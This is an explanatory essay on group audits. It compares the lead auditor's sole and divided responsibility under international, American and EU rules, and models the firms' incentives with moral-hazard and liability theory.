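The lead auditor's options depend on the reason for the refusal. If local law only forbids C's auditor to send papers abroad, the lead auditor's staff can travel to read them, or view them remotely where that is legal. C's auditor could also write a memorandum on its work or discuss it with the lead auditor. If C's auditor will not cooperate at all, the lead auditor has to turn to the group's access rights, the group's representatives on C's board and public information. It can also examine the figures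 that the group's accountants obtained from C to calculate the group's share of C's profit.

The lead auditor may need less evidence on C than on B. If C had overstated its receivables by 30 million, the group's share of the error would be about 9 million before tax. That is below the 15 million that would be material to the group, although it could still matter when combined with other errors. The lead auditor may consider the size of the group's stake when setting a limit for C.

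C's refusal may also cast doubt on the group's use of the equity method, because a group that cannot persuade C to give access to its records may have little influence over it. The IAASB therefore suggests that the lead auditor consider whether the restriction is consistent with management's claim that the method is appropriate.

If the lead auditor still lacks evidence, it must modify its opinion. The IAASB provides a model report for a group with total assets of 60 million, including a 15 million stake in a foreign company, XYZ. The lead auditor has had no access to XYZ's records, managers or auditor. It has read XYZ's audited accounts, including the auditor's report, and the group's own information about XYZ, but this is not enough. It therefore gives a qualified opinion, saying that the group accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of what it could not check.

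The lead auditor should give a qualified opinion only if the possible effects are material but not pervasive, roughly meaning they do not undermine the accounts as a whole. If the effects are pervasive, the lead auditor must disclaim an opinion, that is, decline to give one. Company C holds 4.5 percent of the group's assets, so a qualification is much more likely than a disclaimer.

The lead auditor has fewer options if the group's managers block access. If the gap would lead to a disclaimer, the lead auditor must turn down a new audit or resign from an existing one, and may stay and disclaim only where the law does not let it leave. It may also need to reconsider whether it can trust what those managers have told it. Because C's auditor refused access, not the group's managers, the lead auditor can stay on and qualify its opinion.

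The lead auditor may mention the other firm to explain the gap. In the model report, the lead auditor writes that it was "denied access to the financial information, management, and the auditors of XYZ". It could similarly write that C's auditor refused to show its files, but not that C's auditor found C's accounts fair and that the group opinion rests on that finding.

As a result, readers of the model report learn that XYZ has auditors, but not who they are or what they concluded. If an American lead auditor had divided responsibility, readers could have found out both.

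### Full responsibility in European law

The European Union has put the lead auditor's responsibility into law. Article 27 of *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) requires member states to ensure that the lead auditor "bears the full responsibility" for the audit report on the group accounts. The European Commission (2004) wrote in its proposal that it had added this rule in light of recent corporate scandals. The European Union has kept the rule through six rounds of amendments, the latest in February 2026.

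Each member state has to write the directive's rule into its own law. Irish company law follows the directive's wording closely, as Better Regulation's *Audit of group accounts responsibility of group auditor* (2018) shows. The European Union also applies the principle to a group's sustainability reporting. Under a provision that Better Regulation reproduces, the lead auditor bears full responsibility for the assurance report, including parts that other providers examined.

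Article 27 also requires the lead auditor to review the other auditors' work and document that review. As a condition of relying on Firm ABC, the lead auditor must ask the firm to agree to hand over relevant papers during the audit. If the lead auditor cannot carry out the review, it must inform its regulator, whereas under the international standard alone that duty depends on local law. It must also take appropriate measures, which can include doing or outsourcing further audit work at the subsidiary. This option suits B, because the parent can order B to open its books, but it is of little use for Company C, which the parent has no power to direct.

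The United Kingdom, now outside the European Union, also gives the lead auditor a strong claim on the other firm's papers. According to ICAEW, the lead auditor needs full access to them, whether the other firm is in the UK or abroad. The Companies Act 2006 requires other auditors in the UK to give this access.

### Responsibility for the opinion and liability for losses

National law, not Article 27 or paragraph 53, determines who pays if the opinion on the group proves wrong. It governs who can sue, what they must prove, whether damages are capped and how several firms share the cost.

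Suppose an investor buys shares in the group and the 30 million is then discovered. Although the lead auditor cannot disown its opinion on B, it can argue that it supervised Firm ABC carefully and that the firm hid its failings. The standard makes Firm ABC part of the lead auditor's team, but a court would have to decide whether the firm's carelessness legally counts as the lead auditor's own. If the lead auditor loses, it may try to recover some of the money from Firm ABC under their contract or national law. The words "solely responsible" in the report do not by themselves prevent such a claim.

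The directive's rule on outsourcing is similarly narrow. A lead auditor that hires another firm for part of an audit keeps its responsibility "towards the audited entity" (the client). That clause does not settle what the lead auditor owes investors.

Two lead auditors that follow identical auditing standards in different countries may therefore face very different financial risks over B. Where investors can rarely recover anything from an auditor, the pressure to supervise Firm ABC properly has to come mostly from the regulator. Article 27 requires the lead auditor to produce its records of Firm ABC's work on request, so a regulator can find a careless review even when nobody has lost money.

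## Why the standard setters reached opposite answers

The IAASB once allowed lead auditors to divide responsibility. When it began to rewrite its group-audit standard in 2002, it planned to keep the option, but in July 2007 its members voted unanimously for a standard without it. American standard setters heard much the same arguments and kept the option. Minutes, drafts and comment letters record the reasons each side gave in public, though the boards and their critics may have had others.

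### An inherited American rule

The PCAOB inherited its rule on divided responsibility from the AICPA and did not have to defend it. According to the SEC, the AICPA put its 1971 statement into its consolidated standards as section 543 in 1972, and the PCAOB adopted that section in April 2003 with the rest of the profession's rules. The PCAOB was new and needed a complete set of rules quickly, so the adoption is weak evidence that its members had weighed the merits of dividing responsibility.

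The PCAOB returned to the subject in 2016, in a project to make lead auditors supervise other firms more closely. The first proposal already contained a separate standard for divided responsibility, so the PCAOB assumed the option would remain and was asking how to regulate it. It received 64 letters over three rounds of consultation. Commenters generally supported the project's aim and asked for changes or clearer wording.

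The PCAOB kept the option to divide responsibility mainly for companies that might otherwise find no auditor. There are probably few such companies, because groups audited under the international standard have done without the option for years. About 40 audits a year involve division. Keeping the option is a modest concession if those are the audits that need it, but AS 1206 does not require proof that they do.

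### The IAASB changes its mind

The IAASB's early reasoning is recorded mainly in minutes, which Hoang, Luo and Salterio (2018) quote at length in *Group audits*. At a meeting in South Africa in 2002, the board tentatively decided to keep divided responsibility "as a result of the legal frameworks of certain countries", accommodating national rules that allowed the practice. It confirmed the decision without discussion at its next meeting and with little debate at the one after that.

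Under a draft from December 2002, a lead auditor that took sole responsibility would have sent the other auditor a letter of instruction covering the main risks, the size of error that mattered, the timetable and the form its report should take. One that divided responsibility would ordinarily have checked only the other firm's qualifications, independence, competence, resources and quality control.

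In May 2003 the European Commission's representative on the IAASB's advisory group objected, saying that the Commission preferred sole responsibility. The board decided that if it kept the option to divide responsibility, it would have to publish a conceptual reason for doing so. On 30 June the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, raised the matter at a meeting where nobody had planned to discuss it. IOSCO urged the board to settle on one approach and to write the standard to achieve the best audit quality rather than to reflect current practice.

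IOSCO was assuming that one approach was better. At the board's July meeting, a member not named in the minutes challenged that assumption by asking, "Does the one approach render a better outcome (audit)?" It was the right question, but nobody could have answered it from research on group audits. Hoang and colleagues later searched for studies on the subject from before 2003 and found none.

The board went ahead with the option in its first public draft, announced on 22 December 2003 by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), which the IAASB was then part of. Under the draft, lead auditors could divide responsibility where national standards provided for it and national law permitted it.

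The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together bank supervisors and central banks from thirteen countries, including the United States, wanted much tighter limits. In its letter on the *Exposure Drafts on Group Audits and The Auditor's Report* (2004), the committee asked the IAASB to allow division only where national law "requires" it. American rules permit a lead auditor to divide responsibility but do not require it, so a country with similar rules could no longer have offered the choice under the international standard.

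The committee also noticed that the draft contained very little guidance on division, and took this as a sign that the board did not believe in it. If the board insisted on keeping the option, the committee wanted it to state a preference for sole responsibility and to review division regularly with the aim of ending it. The lead auditor would also have had to get the group's board to confirm in writing that its members understood the arrangement.

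The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), published a month before the Basel Committee's letter, already contained the full-responsibility rule that became Article 27. The Commission also planned in it to have all audits required by European law follow the IAASB's standards, provided that it judged those standards to be of high quality and good for Europe. The IAASB's standards could therefore become binding across the European Union, and a standard that allowed divided responsibility would have conflicted with Article 27. The board did not give this as a reason for changing its mind, but it is hard to believe that its members overlooked it.

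In *Developing a research synthesis to provide a proof of concept* (2018), Hoang, Luo and Salterio describe the board's position on division as a key reason it withdrew the first draft after public pressure. The second draft, in March 2005, no longer distinguished between full and divided responsibility, and neither did the third draft a year later or the final standard.

Each board ended up with the rule that fitted the law around it. The PCAOB kept the option to divide responsibility in a country where SEC rules already required companies to file a referred-to auditor's report and securities law already let an accountant certify only part of a set of accounts. The IAASB abolished the option, and the European Union was moving towards full responsibility for the lead auditor. Accountants' interest in limiting their own liability explains the split less well, because practising accountants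 dominated the IAASB, while American law allows no more than two accountants among the PCAOB's five members.

### The IAASB's argument from evidence

In Accounting Today's *IAASB issues new proposal on handling of group audits*, John Kellas, who chaired the IAASB in 2006, gave a practical reason for the change. He said the board had tried to write mainly for sole responsibility while acknowledging division, but found the result unsatisfactory, so it decided to write a standard for a lead auditor that takes sole responsibility. This explains why the board wanted a single rule, but the board could also have solved the drafting problem by giving division its own standard, as the PCAOB later did.

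The fuller argument appears in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2007), which its staff wrote to explain the final standard. It has four premises:

1. The lead partner is responsible for giving the opinion on the group accounts.
2. To have enough evidence for that opinion, the lead auditor must decide what work to do on the consolidation and on each component, whoever carries it out.
3. The lead auditor's procedures are the same whether it accepts full or divided responsibility.
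4. If the lead auditor cannot get enough evidence on a component, its audit has a gap, and it must consider what the gap does to its opinion.

If all four are true, a reference to Firm ABC has no purpose. A lead auditor that has done the required work on B can stand behind B's figures itself, and one that has not should disclose that gap.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which was wrong as a description of practice. American lead auditors that divided responsibility did far less work on the component than those that supervised it, and the IAASB's own 2002 draft allowed for the same difference. The premise makes sense only as a rule that the board wanted to introduce, but whether to introduce it was what was in dispute.

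The second premise has a similar problem. Firm ABC is independent and qualified, has audited B, and has signed an opinion on B's accounts. The IAASB assumed that the lead auditor needs more than this. Under American rules, the signed opinion can be enough if certain conditions hold. Much of the disagreement is about whether another firm's conclusion counts as evidence when the lead auditor has not seen the work behind it.

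On that point the IAASB had the stronger case. If Firm ABC wrote to too few of B's customers and missed the 30 million, its clean opinion would read the same as that of a firm that had tested thoroughly. The lead auditor can't tell the two apart without looking at the work. An American lead auditor could answer that it never claimed to know how thorough the testing was, since it tells readers that its opinion on B is based solely on Firm ABC's report. That is honest, but it leaves readers to judge Firm ABC themselves, and they probably know less about it than the lead auditor does.

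Most respondents supported the IAASB's approach in 2005, and support continued in 2006. A small number still wanted division, and the board concluded that they had offered no new arguments, though the old ones may still have been good. Hoang and colleagues point out that the people who comment on draft auditing standards are overwhelmingly accounting firms and practitioners, so the majority view among respondents doesn't show what readers of accounts wanted. The staff cited respondents' views to explain why the board ended division, but cited no study or inspection finding. The board member's question from 2003 had still not been answered when the board voted.

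### One firm to answer for everything

Supporters of sole responsibility also argue that an investor in the group, who reads one opinion on one set of accounts and has never dealt with Firm ABC, cannot easily find out whether the firm is any good. The lead auditor is better placed to do so. They conclude that the lead auditor should answer for the whole opinion, so that the investor does not have to work out which firm was responsible for which figure.

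This argument is convincing when an error lies between the two firms' work, such as a sale between group companies that nobody removed from the group total. If responsibility is divided, each firm might say the other should have caught it. The American rules reduce this risk by leaving the lead auditor responsible for its work on the consolidation.

The 30 million in receivables differs because it lies wholly within B. Under sole responsibility, investors bring their claim against the lead auditor, which is probably larger and easier to reach. Some might prefer that, while others might prefer a claim against the firm that made the mistake.

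When the IAASB later drafted ISA 600 (Revised), PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, raised a different objection. It argued that the board was diminishing the other auditor's responsibility and so placing "excessive sole responsibility on the group engagement partner". A single partner may be unable to oversee thirty subsidiaries properly, and Firm ABC may take less care if its staff see themselves as assistants on another firm's audit.

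The IAASB's standards partly address the first worry, because the lead partner can assign most of the supervision to others, but they do less about the second. Firm ABC remains responsible for its own findings, but it reports them to the lead auditor, and readers of the group accounts may never learn that it took part. PwC had an interest in the outcome, since its own partners would carry the responsibility it called excessive. Its objection is still fair, but a board can respond to it without returning to divided responsibility. PwC asked for clarity on how the partner's duties would work in groups with different structures. A board could also make the other auditor more answerable while keeping the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

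### Whether a firm that can disclaim will check less

The Basel Committee wrote that it could not see the logic of letting auditors choose between the two approaches, presumably because of the incentives. Supervising Firm ABC takes time and money, and a lead auditor that divides responsibility avoids that work and much of the blame for any error in B. The lead auditor is also the one choosing, and it will be most tempted to divide responsibility for the components that are hardest to check, which may be the ones where readers most need a second look.

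Under division, the lead auditor checks less because it does not supervise the audit of B at all. This does not necessarily mean that more errors get through, because Firm ABC has something to lose when its name and report are public, and may do better work. The committee wrote that recent corporate scandals underlined the need for a robust approach to group audits, but it did not name a scandal in which divided responsibility had let an error through.

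Lead auditors in the United States rarely divide responsibility, which gives some reason to doubt that they disclaim it whenever they can. But that is not very reassuring if the few cases include the components that most needed supervision. The committee's fallback proposal would have helped, because a group's directors might well have asked why they had to confirm in writing that nobody at the lead auditor's firm would review the audit of B.

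### No access, or no authority

John Fogarty, a Deloitte & Touche partner who chaired the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, made the most practical argument for division. He called the IAASB's 2006 draft a good standard that would improve practice around the world, and objected only to removing the option to divide responsibility. He told Accounting Today that the option is very useful when the lead auditor has no access to an investee's managers or its auditor. Without it, he said, the lead auditor could only qualify its opinion.

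Company C, whose auditor refused to show its files, is the kind of case he had in mind. C's audit may have been good, but readers of a qualified opinion do not learn that another firm examined C's accounts and found nothing wrong.

The IAASB answered that the reason evidence is missing makes no difference. It made no exception for investees like C, which respondents who favoured division had mentioned. Fogarty overstated his case a little, because a lead auditor can sometimes gather enough evidence from other sources, but he was right about the result when those sources fall short.

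In its 2003 draft, the IAASB wrote that a lead auditor does not expect greater access to a component than the group's own managers have. The Basel Committee called this confusing and inappropriate. It wanted the lead auditor to require the group's managers to secure whatever access the auditor needed, and to consider resigning if serious restrictions remained. That would work for Subsidiary B, because the parent controls it. It would achieve little with Company C, because C's managers can refuse, so the IAASB's sentence was accurate for C.

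Respondents from some countries also told the IAASB that the law there could keep the lead auditor from getting information it needed, or forbid it to turn down or resign from the audit. A lead auditor subject to both rules would have to stay on an audit it could not carry out.

A government's group auditor may lack authority over the other auditors involved. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government's combined accounts, opposed making sole responsibility the only option. According to Accounting Today, it believed this would make the federal audit impossible. Individual departments have their own auditors, and GAO did not appoint them all. "Impossible" may be too strong, since GAO could in principle review the other auditors' work or repeat some of it, but the expense might be hard to justify when each department is already audited.

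The IAASB could not impose its standard on GAO or on American companies, but the AICPA might copy it, because its Auditing Standards Board was trying in principle to bring its standards into line with the international ones. Fogarty saw little chance that the board would accept a ban on dividing responsibility. He expected it at most to adopt the other parts of the new standard. SAS 149 still lets auditors divide responsibility.

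### Telling readers who did the work

Fogarty also argued that a reference is informative because it shows that at least one other firm did part of the audit. Some respondents to the IAASB's 2005 draft made the same point. A reader might view the group accounts differently after learning that another firm audited a fifth of the assets.

The argument is sound, but it only supports naming the other firm. American lead auditors now do that on Form AP without dividing responsibility. That form did not exist in 2006, when Fogarty spoke, so the audit report was the natural place to look for the information.

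The IAASB began from the lead partner's duty to direct and supervise the whole audit and concluded that "as a result" the report must not mention another auditor. That conclusion does not follow from the duty. If stating that the lead auditor's responsibility is undiminished prevents misunderstanding when the law requires the report to name another auditor, it should also do so when the lead auditor chooses to name one.

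The board may have feared that readers would take any mention of a second firm as a disclaimer. When the staff explained the decision, they recorded the request for transparency but did not answer it separately.

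## What incentive theory predicts

In 2003 a member of the IAASB asked whether one approach to group audits gives better results than the other. No research on group audits could settle the question, but economists had already studied a more general problem, in which two parties can each act to prevent a loss, each would rather leave the work to the other, and outsiders see only whether the loss happened. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) is the classic analysis. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of any resulting loss.

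### Two firms and one error

Suppose B's accounts always contain an error, and missing it costs investors 100. Firm ABC, the other auditor, misses the error 20 percent of the time with low effort and 10 percent with high effort, which costs the firm 4 more. The lead auditor can review Firm ABC's work at a cost of 3, and a review halves the chance that the error goes undetected. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentives.

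| What the firms do | Chance of missing the error | Expected loss | Cost of extra effort and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, no review | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| High effort, no review | 10% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Low effort, review | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High effort, review | 5% | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Total cost is lowest when Firm ABC exerts high effort and the other firm reviews its work. But each firm's work makes the other's less valuable. A review saves 10 if Firm ABC's effort was low but only 5 if it was high. High effort likewise saves 10 without a review but only 5 with one.

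Under divided responsibility, each firm bears all losses from its own part, so Firm ABC bears the whole loss of 100. High effort costs it 4 and reduces its expected loss by 10, so it works hard. A review would cost the lead auditor 3 and save money only for Firm ABC, so the lead auditor doesn't review. The total expected cost is 14.

Now suppose the lead auditor bears the whole loss, cannot recover any money from Firm ABC, and cannot tell how hard Firm ABC worked. Firm ABC then has no financial reason to spend 4 on careful work, so it doesn't. The lead auditor expects careless work and reviews it, because spending 3 on the review cuts its expected loss from 20 to 10. The total expected cost is 13, slightly lower than under division, although Firm ABC's own work is worse.

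If the lead auditor can see Firm ABC's effort and pay for it, the lead auditor will offer 4 more for careful work. The lead auditor's expected loss after review then falls from 10 to 5, so it gains 1 from the deal, and the total is 12. This is the strongest theoretical case for sole responsibility, because the firm that bears the loss can also pay for the care that reduces it.

Seeing Firm ABC's effort isn't enough if the lead auditor cannot reward or punish it. Suppose the firms split the loss equally and the lead auditor sees how hard Firm ABC worked before deciding whether to review. If Firm ABC works hard, the lead auditor won't review, because a review would save it only 2.5. Firm ABC then expects to pay 5 in damages plus 4 for its effort. If Firm ABC is careless, the lead auditor reviews, and Firm ABC expects to pay only 5. Firm ABC therefore chooses to be careless, knowing that the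 lead auditor will review.

The firms might also collude against the people who depend on them. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents who work in sequence and share information that their principal, the person they work for, does not have. A lead auditor that saw careless work and kept quiet would be in a similar position. The total of 12 therefore also holds only if the lead auditor actually loses 100 when the error gets through.

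### Why splitting the loss fails

No split of the 100 between the two firms can induce both the lead auditor to review and Firm ABC to work hard. Reviewing careful work saves 5 in expected losses, and the lead auditor will do it only if its share of that 5 is at least 3, so it must bear at least 60 percent of the loss. When Firm ABC expects a review, it will work hard only if its share of the same 5 is at least 4, so it must bear at least 80 percent. These minimum shares add up to 140 percent.

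An even split makes the result harder to predict. Firm ABC works hard if it expects no review, and the lead auditor reviews if it expects careless work. The firms may settle on either arrangement, with a total of 14 or 13. Each firm prefers the one where the other does the extra work. If each expects the other to do it, neither does, and the total is 20.

Joint audits, in which two firms sign one opinion, can create a similar problem. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) finds in a theoretical model that when a big firm is paired with a small one, one firm may free ride on the other's effort, and the evidence may be less precise as a result.

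Holmstrom's result is more general. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on the article, gives a clear proof. Suppose the members of a team divide everything they produce among themselves, and one of them slacks a little, so that output falls by 1. Nobody knows who slacked, so a rule that deters slacking has to cut everybody's pay. If the team was working at the best possible level, slacking would save any member effort worth about 1, so each must lose at least that much pay. In a team of two, total pay would have to fall by about 2, but the output they share has fallen by only 1.

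The theorem covers people who can adjust their effort by small amounts. When the choice is all or nothing, as in the audit model, a split can work if effort costs little. If high effort and a review each cost 2, each firm would need to bear only 40 percent of the loss to have enough reason to do its part, so an even split would work. The split fails at the original costs because they add up to 7, while once one firm has done its part, the other's work saves only 5.

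Holmstrom's solution drops the requirement that the shares add up to the total. An outsider pays each member a bonus if the team meets its target and keeps the money otherwise. The equivalent in an audit is to make the firms pay more in total than investors lost. If the lead auditor were liable for a little over 60 and Firm ABC for a little over 80, both would do their part. The extra 40 could go to a regulator as a fine, so that investors do not receive more than they lost.

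Better information can also solve the incentive problem. *Joint Production in Teams*, a later discussion paper, shows that sharing can work without outside money if the team's output has enough separate dimensions. Two firms that each choose only how hard to work need more than two dimensions. A missed error provides only one, but working papers may reveal more, such as how many customers Firm ABC wrote to and what the lead auditor asked about them.

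### Joint and proportionate liability

The law can divide a loss among wrongdoers in different ways. Under joint and several liability, an injured investor can collect the full amount from any one of them, and the one who pays may have a right to recover part of it from the others, called a right of contribution. Under proportionate liability, also called several-only or non-joint liability, each pays only its own share. Chan and Pae (1998), in *An Analysis of the Economic Consequences of the Proportionate Liability Rule*, note that large American accounting firms had pressed for an end to joint and several liability, and that a 1995 securities law replaced it with proportionate liability.

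Both rules assume that several parties are liable for one loss, so neither is the same as sole or divided responsibility. Divided responsibility treats the group audit as if each firm's mistakes caused a separate loss. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) finds that proportionate liability works well for separate losses because each party bears the cost of its own mistake. But if B's receivables contain an error, the lead auditor could also have prevented the loss by reviewing Firm ABC's work, and divided responsibility ignores this.

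So far the model has assumed strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) analyse two companies that dump waste in the same landfill. If both can pay, joint and proportionate liability have the same effect under strict liability. Both companies dump too much, because some of the extra damage each one causes adds to the other's bill.

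The result changes under a negligence rule, which makes only careless parties pay. Suppose a court can tell whether Firm ABC worked hard and whether the lead auditor reviewed, and charges a careless firm for the extra loss it caused. If only Firm ABC is careless, the expected loss rises from 5 to 10. Under joint and several liability, Firm ABC must pay all of the extra 5, more than the 4 it saved. If only the lead auditor skips its review, it also must pay an extra 5 but saves only 3. Both firms therefore do their work, and the total cost is 12.

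Under proportionate liability with equal shares, a careless Firm ABC would pay only 2.5. Investors could not collect the other half, because the lead auditor had done nothing wrong. Firm ABC would then prefer to save the 4. The total would return to 13 or 14, as with an even split under strict liability.

The negligence rule avoids Holmstrom's problem because the court looks at effort as well as results, and the firms' payments need not add up to 100. If both firms were careful and still missed the error, investors bear the loss. The rule is closer to how the law treats auditors, but it reaches 12 only if investors can sue both firms and the court expects a review. With divided responsibility, the lead auditor has no duty to review, so a court cannot fault it for not reviewing. With sole responsibility, investors in the group may have no claim against Firm ABC, which would again tempt the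 firm to do careless work.

A firm also cannot pay more than it has. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) gives the example of a company with 1 million dollars that might cause 10 million dollars of damage. The company behaves as though the damage were only 1 million. If Firm ABC has assets of 30, high effort reduces the damages it expects to pay by only 3, so it won't spend the 4 that high effort costs. Under divided responsibility nobody reviews its work either, and the total rises to 20. If a wealthy lead auditor bears the loss, the total stays at 13.

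This favours sole responsibility when the other auditor is small, provided the lead auditor can afford the loss. Kornhauser and Revesz warn of a "domino" effect under joint and several liability. If one party has no money, the other must cover all the damages, and if those far exceed what it can pay, it may also act as though it had nothing to lose. They conclude that neither liability rule is always better when the parties have limited money.

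### When a review catches little

Sole responsibility has a small advantage in the basic model, 13 against 14, which depends on the review catching half of what Firm ABC missed. A review might catch only a tenth if the lead auditor sees only a short memorandum or if Firm ABC invented customers' replies.

A review of careless work now reduces the chance of a missed error from 20 to 18 percent. This would save the lead auditor 2 but cost 3, so the lead auditor stops reviewing. Firm ABC still has nothing to lose and still does careless work, so the total under sole responsibility is 20. If an auditing standard made the lead auditor review anyway, the total would be 21. Under divided responsibility, Firm ABC works hard as before and the total remains 14.

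| Arrangement | Review catches half of misses | Review catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Divided responsibility | 14 | 14 |
| Sole responsibility, effort hidden | 13 | 20 |
| Sole responsibility, effort visible and paid for | 12 | 14 |

When the other firm's effort is hidden, sole responsibility does as well as division if the lead auditor's review catches 45 percent of misses. Such a review lowers the expected loss from careless work to 11, and its cost brings the total to 14, the same as under division. Sole responsibility does better only if the review catches more. The ranking therefore depends on whether the lead auditor can see the other firm's effort and, if it can't, on how much its review can catch.

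The model does not include the option of qualifying the opinion, so the totals of 20 and 21 are for a lead auditor that gives a clean opinion on work it can neither see nor properly check.

### Recourse, insurance and reputation

In the basic model of sole responsibility, the lead auditor has no recourse, meaning it cannot recover money from Firm ABC. If it could always recover a fixed share, the firms would be splitting the loss, and no split works. Recovering the whole 100 would give the same result as divided responsibility, with no review and a total of 14.

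Recourse that depends on fault is much better. Suppose the lead auditor pays investors 100 and can recover more than 40 from Firm ABC, but only by proving that Firm ABC was careless. With a review, careless work leaves a 10 percent chance of a missed error, so Firm ABC expects to pay more than 4 and prefers to work hard. The lead auditor still bears the full loss when Firm ABC was careful, so it also has a reason to review. The total is 12, even though the lead auditor could not see Firm ABC's effort at the time. If the lead auditor can recover the full 100, it needs to prove carelessness only a little over 40 percent of the time. A contract that caps Firm ABC's liability, or a foreign court that will not enforce the claim, could remove this advantage.

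Insurance can weaken incentives just as a lack of assets does. If Firm ABC's insurer covers 70 of the 100, Firm ABC again has only 30 at stake and does careless work. A lead auditor with slightly more generous cover would also stop reviewing. An insurer can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after a claim or by checking a firm's work before selling the policy. Incentives also weaken when missed errors are never discovered. If only a third of them are discovered, high effort lowers Firm ABC's expected damages by about 3.3, which is less than the effort costs.

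Reputation, by contrast, strengthens incentives, because a firm may lose clients on top of any damages it pays. If the lead auditor bears the 100 and Firm ABC expects to lose business worth more than 80 whenever an error in B becomes known, both will do their part. This requires clients to learn that Firm ABC audited B, which is a reason to name the firm even when the lead auditor keeps full responsibility.

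However, naming may weaken monitoring. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2022) models a rule that discloses the names of individual audit partners within a firm. Partners have more reason to protect their own reputations but less reason to monitor each other, and audit quality can fall. Two separate firms are in a somewhat different position, because in the numerical model a lead auditor that still owes investors the whole 100 would keep reviewing whatever happened to its reputation. The risk is greater where damages are rare and auditors are careful mainly to protect their reputations.

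Regulators can impose penalties on top of damages, even when no error gets through. These penalties are a practical form of Holmstrom's outside money. Suppose Firm ABC bears the full 100 and a regulator fines the lead auditor whenever it fails to review. Firm ABC works hard, because even with a review its effort saves 5 and costs 4. The lead auditor reviews to avoid the fine, and the total is 12. No current form of divided responsibility works like this. The regulator would also have to recognise a superficial review, because otherwise the lead auditor would produce the paperwork without properly reviewing the work.

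Who bears responsibility also affects which firm the lead auditor chooses. A lead auditor that bears the whole loss expects a total cost of 13 with a careless other auditor and 8, before any extra fee, with one it knows to be careful. It would therefore pay up to 5 more for the careful firm, which needs only 4 more to cover its costs. Under divided responsibility, the lead auditor has little financial reason to pay extra, as long as the other firm meets the conditions for making reference.

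Jacob and Lovat reach a related conclusion about a factory operator that buys safer technology from a supplier. If the supplier has no competitors, it can charge for the full value of the safety it provides, so it has the right incentive to improve the technology even if it bears the smallest possible share of the liability. In that case, Jacob and Lovat recommend putting as much of the liability as possible on the operator. The argument depends on the buyer knowing what it is buying. The quality of an audit is harder to judge than that of a turbine, and B may have chosen its own auditor before the lead auditor had any say.

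An audit takes judgement as well as effort. *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes* finds that a proportionate rule reduces audit risk, the risk of a wrong opinion, if it gives auditors enough relief from liability and they choose only how hard to work. The result no longer holds when auditors must also interpret inconclusive evidence. In the numerical model, Firm ABC either finds the error or misses it, and never has to make a judgement such as whether a late payment means that a customer cannot pay.

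### Declaring one party responsible

*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2025, *Management Science*) gives a different reason for making one party responsible. It models a manager who dislikes punishing innocent people and sees only whether a team succeeded. The team needs work from at least two members, one of whom has to take charge and ask the others for help. The members get the chance to take charge one after another, in an order the manager does not know.

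If the manager declares everyone responsible and the team fails, only the last member who could have taken charge caused the failure, because when anyone earlier held back, somebody else could still have stepped in. In a team of two, the manager can't be more than 50 percent sure which member was last, and if she cares enough about not punishing an innocent person, she punishes nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them takes charge. Li and Schnedler call this "reputation free riding". It does not arise if the manager is willing to punish the whole team, as in Holmstrom's scheme.

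Declaring one member responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot punish the others. That member then knows that only he will be blamed for a failure, so he takes charge and asks for help. If the manager could still punish the others, everybody would go back to waiting for someone else to act.

Li and Schnedler's paper supports sole responsibility when the other team members are fully protected. Group audits do not meet this condition, because Firm ABC remains answerable for its own findings under the international standard and a regulator may punish it. In the numerical model, full protection for Firm ABC leads to careless work. The two models give different results because Li and Schnedler assume that team members see what the others have contributed and feel bad about refusing a colleague who has already done his share. Their result is therefore closest to the case in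 which the lead auditor can see Firm ABC's effort and obtain more of it.

Courts and regulators also know more than the manager in the model. After a failure, they can read working papers and often work out which firm tested too little, so they have less reason to leave both unpunished. An audit can miss an error by chance, even when both firms were careful. Li and Schnedler say their remedy still works when chance affects the results, provided the effect isn't too large and the manager accepts that she will occasionally punish an innocent person.

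If only one team member can get the others to work, and the manager can punish that member, then that member is responsible in practice and no formal declaration is needed. A lead auditor that can instruct Firm ABC and check its work is in much the same position. The lead auditor has no such power over Company C's auditor, which refuses to cooperate. In the paper's model, a team fails if no member can get the others to help, whoever is formally responsible.

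## What audit reports, restatements and lawsuits show

In the numerical model, the better arrangement depended on how many of Firm ABC's misses a review would catch. Nobody outside the two firms can observe that number, because reviewers do not publish what they sent back for more testing. Researchers have to rely on public records of the report's wording, the audit fee, later corrections to the accounts, and lawsuits. They call this archival research because it uses existing records instead of an experiment.

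### How often lead auditors divide responsibility

Bethany Courson, Keith Czerney, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson found that lead auditors disclosed divided responsibility in only 1.46 percent of the audits they studied. The figure comes from *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*, a summary of their work by Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school where Schmidt teaches.

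Lead auditors have many opportunities to divide responsibility. According to the SEC, American members of the six largest accounting networks used at least one other firm in 39 percent of their public company audits in 2021, and foreign members did so in 58 percent. One lead auditor used 63 other firms on a single audit. In about a fifth of the audits that involved other firms, those firms worked more than 30 percent of the hours.

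Texas McCombs gives foreign subsidiaries and equity investments as typical reasons to divide responsibility. Division seems to be absent from some parts of the market, such as audits of brokers and dealers, where PCAOB staff found no cases of it. None of these figures include state and local governments, where lead auditors have more reason to divide responsibility because separately run bodies have their own auditors.

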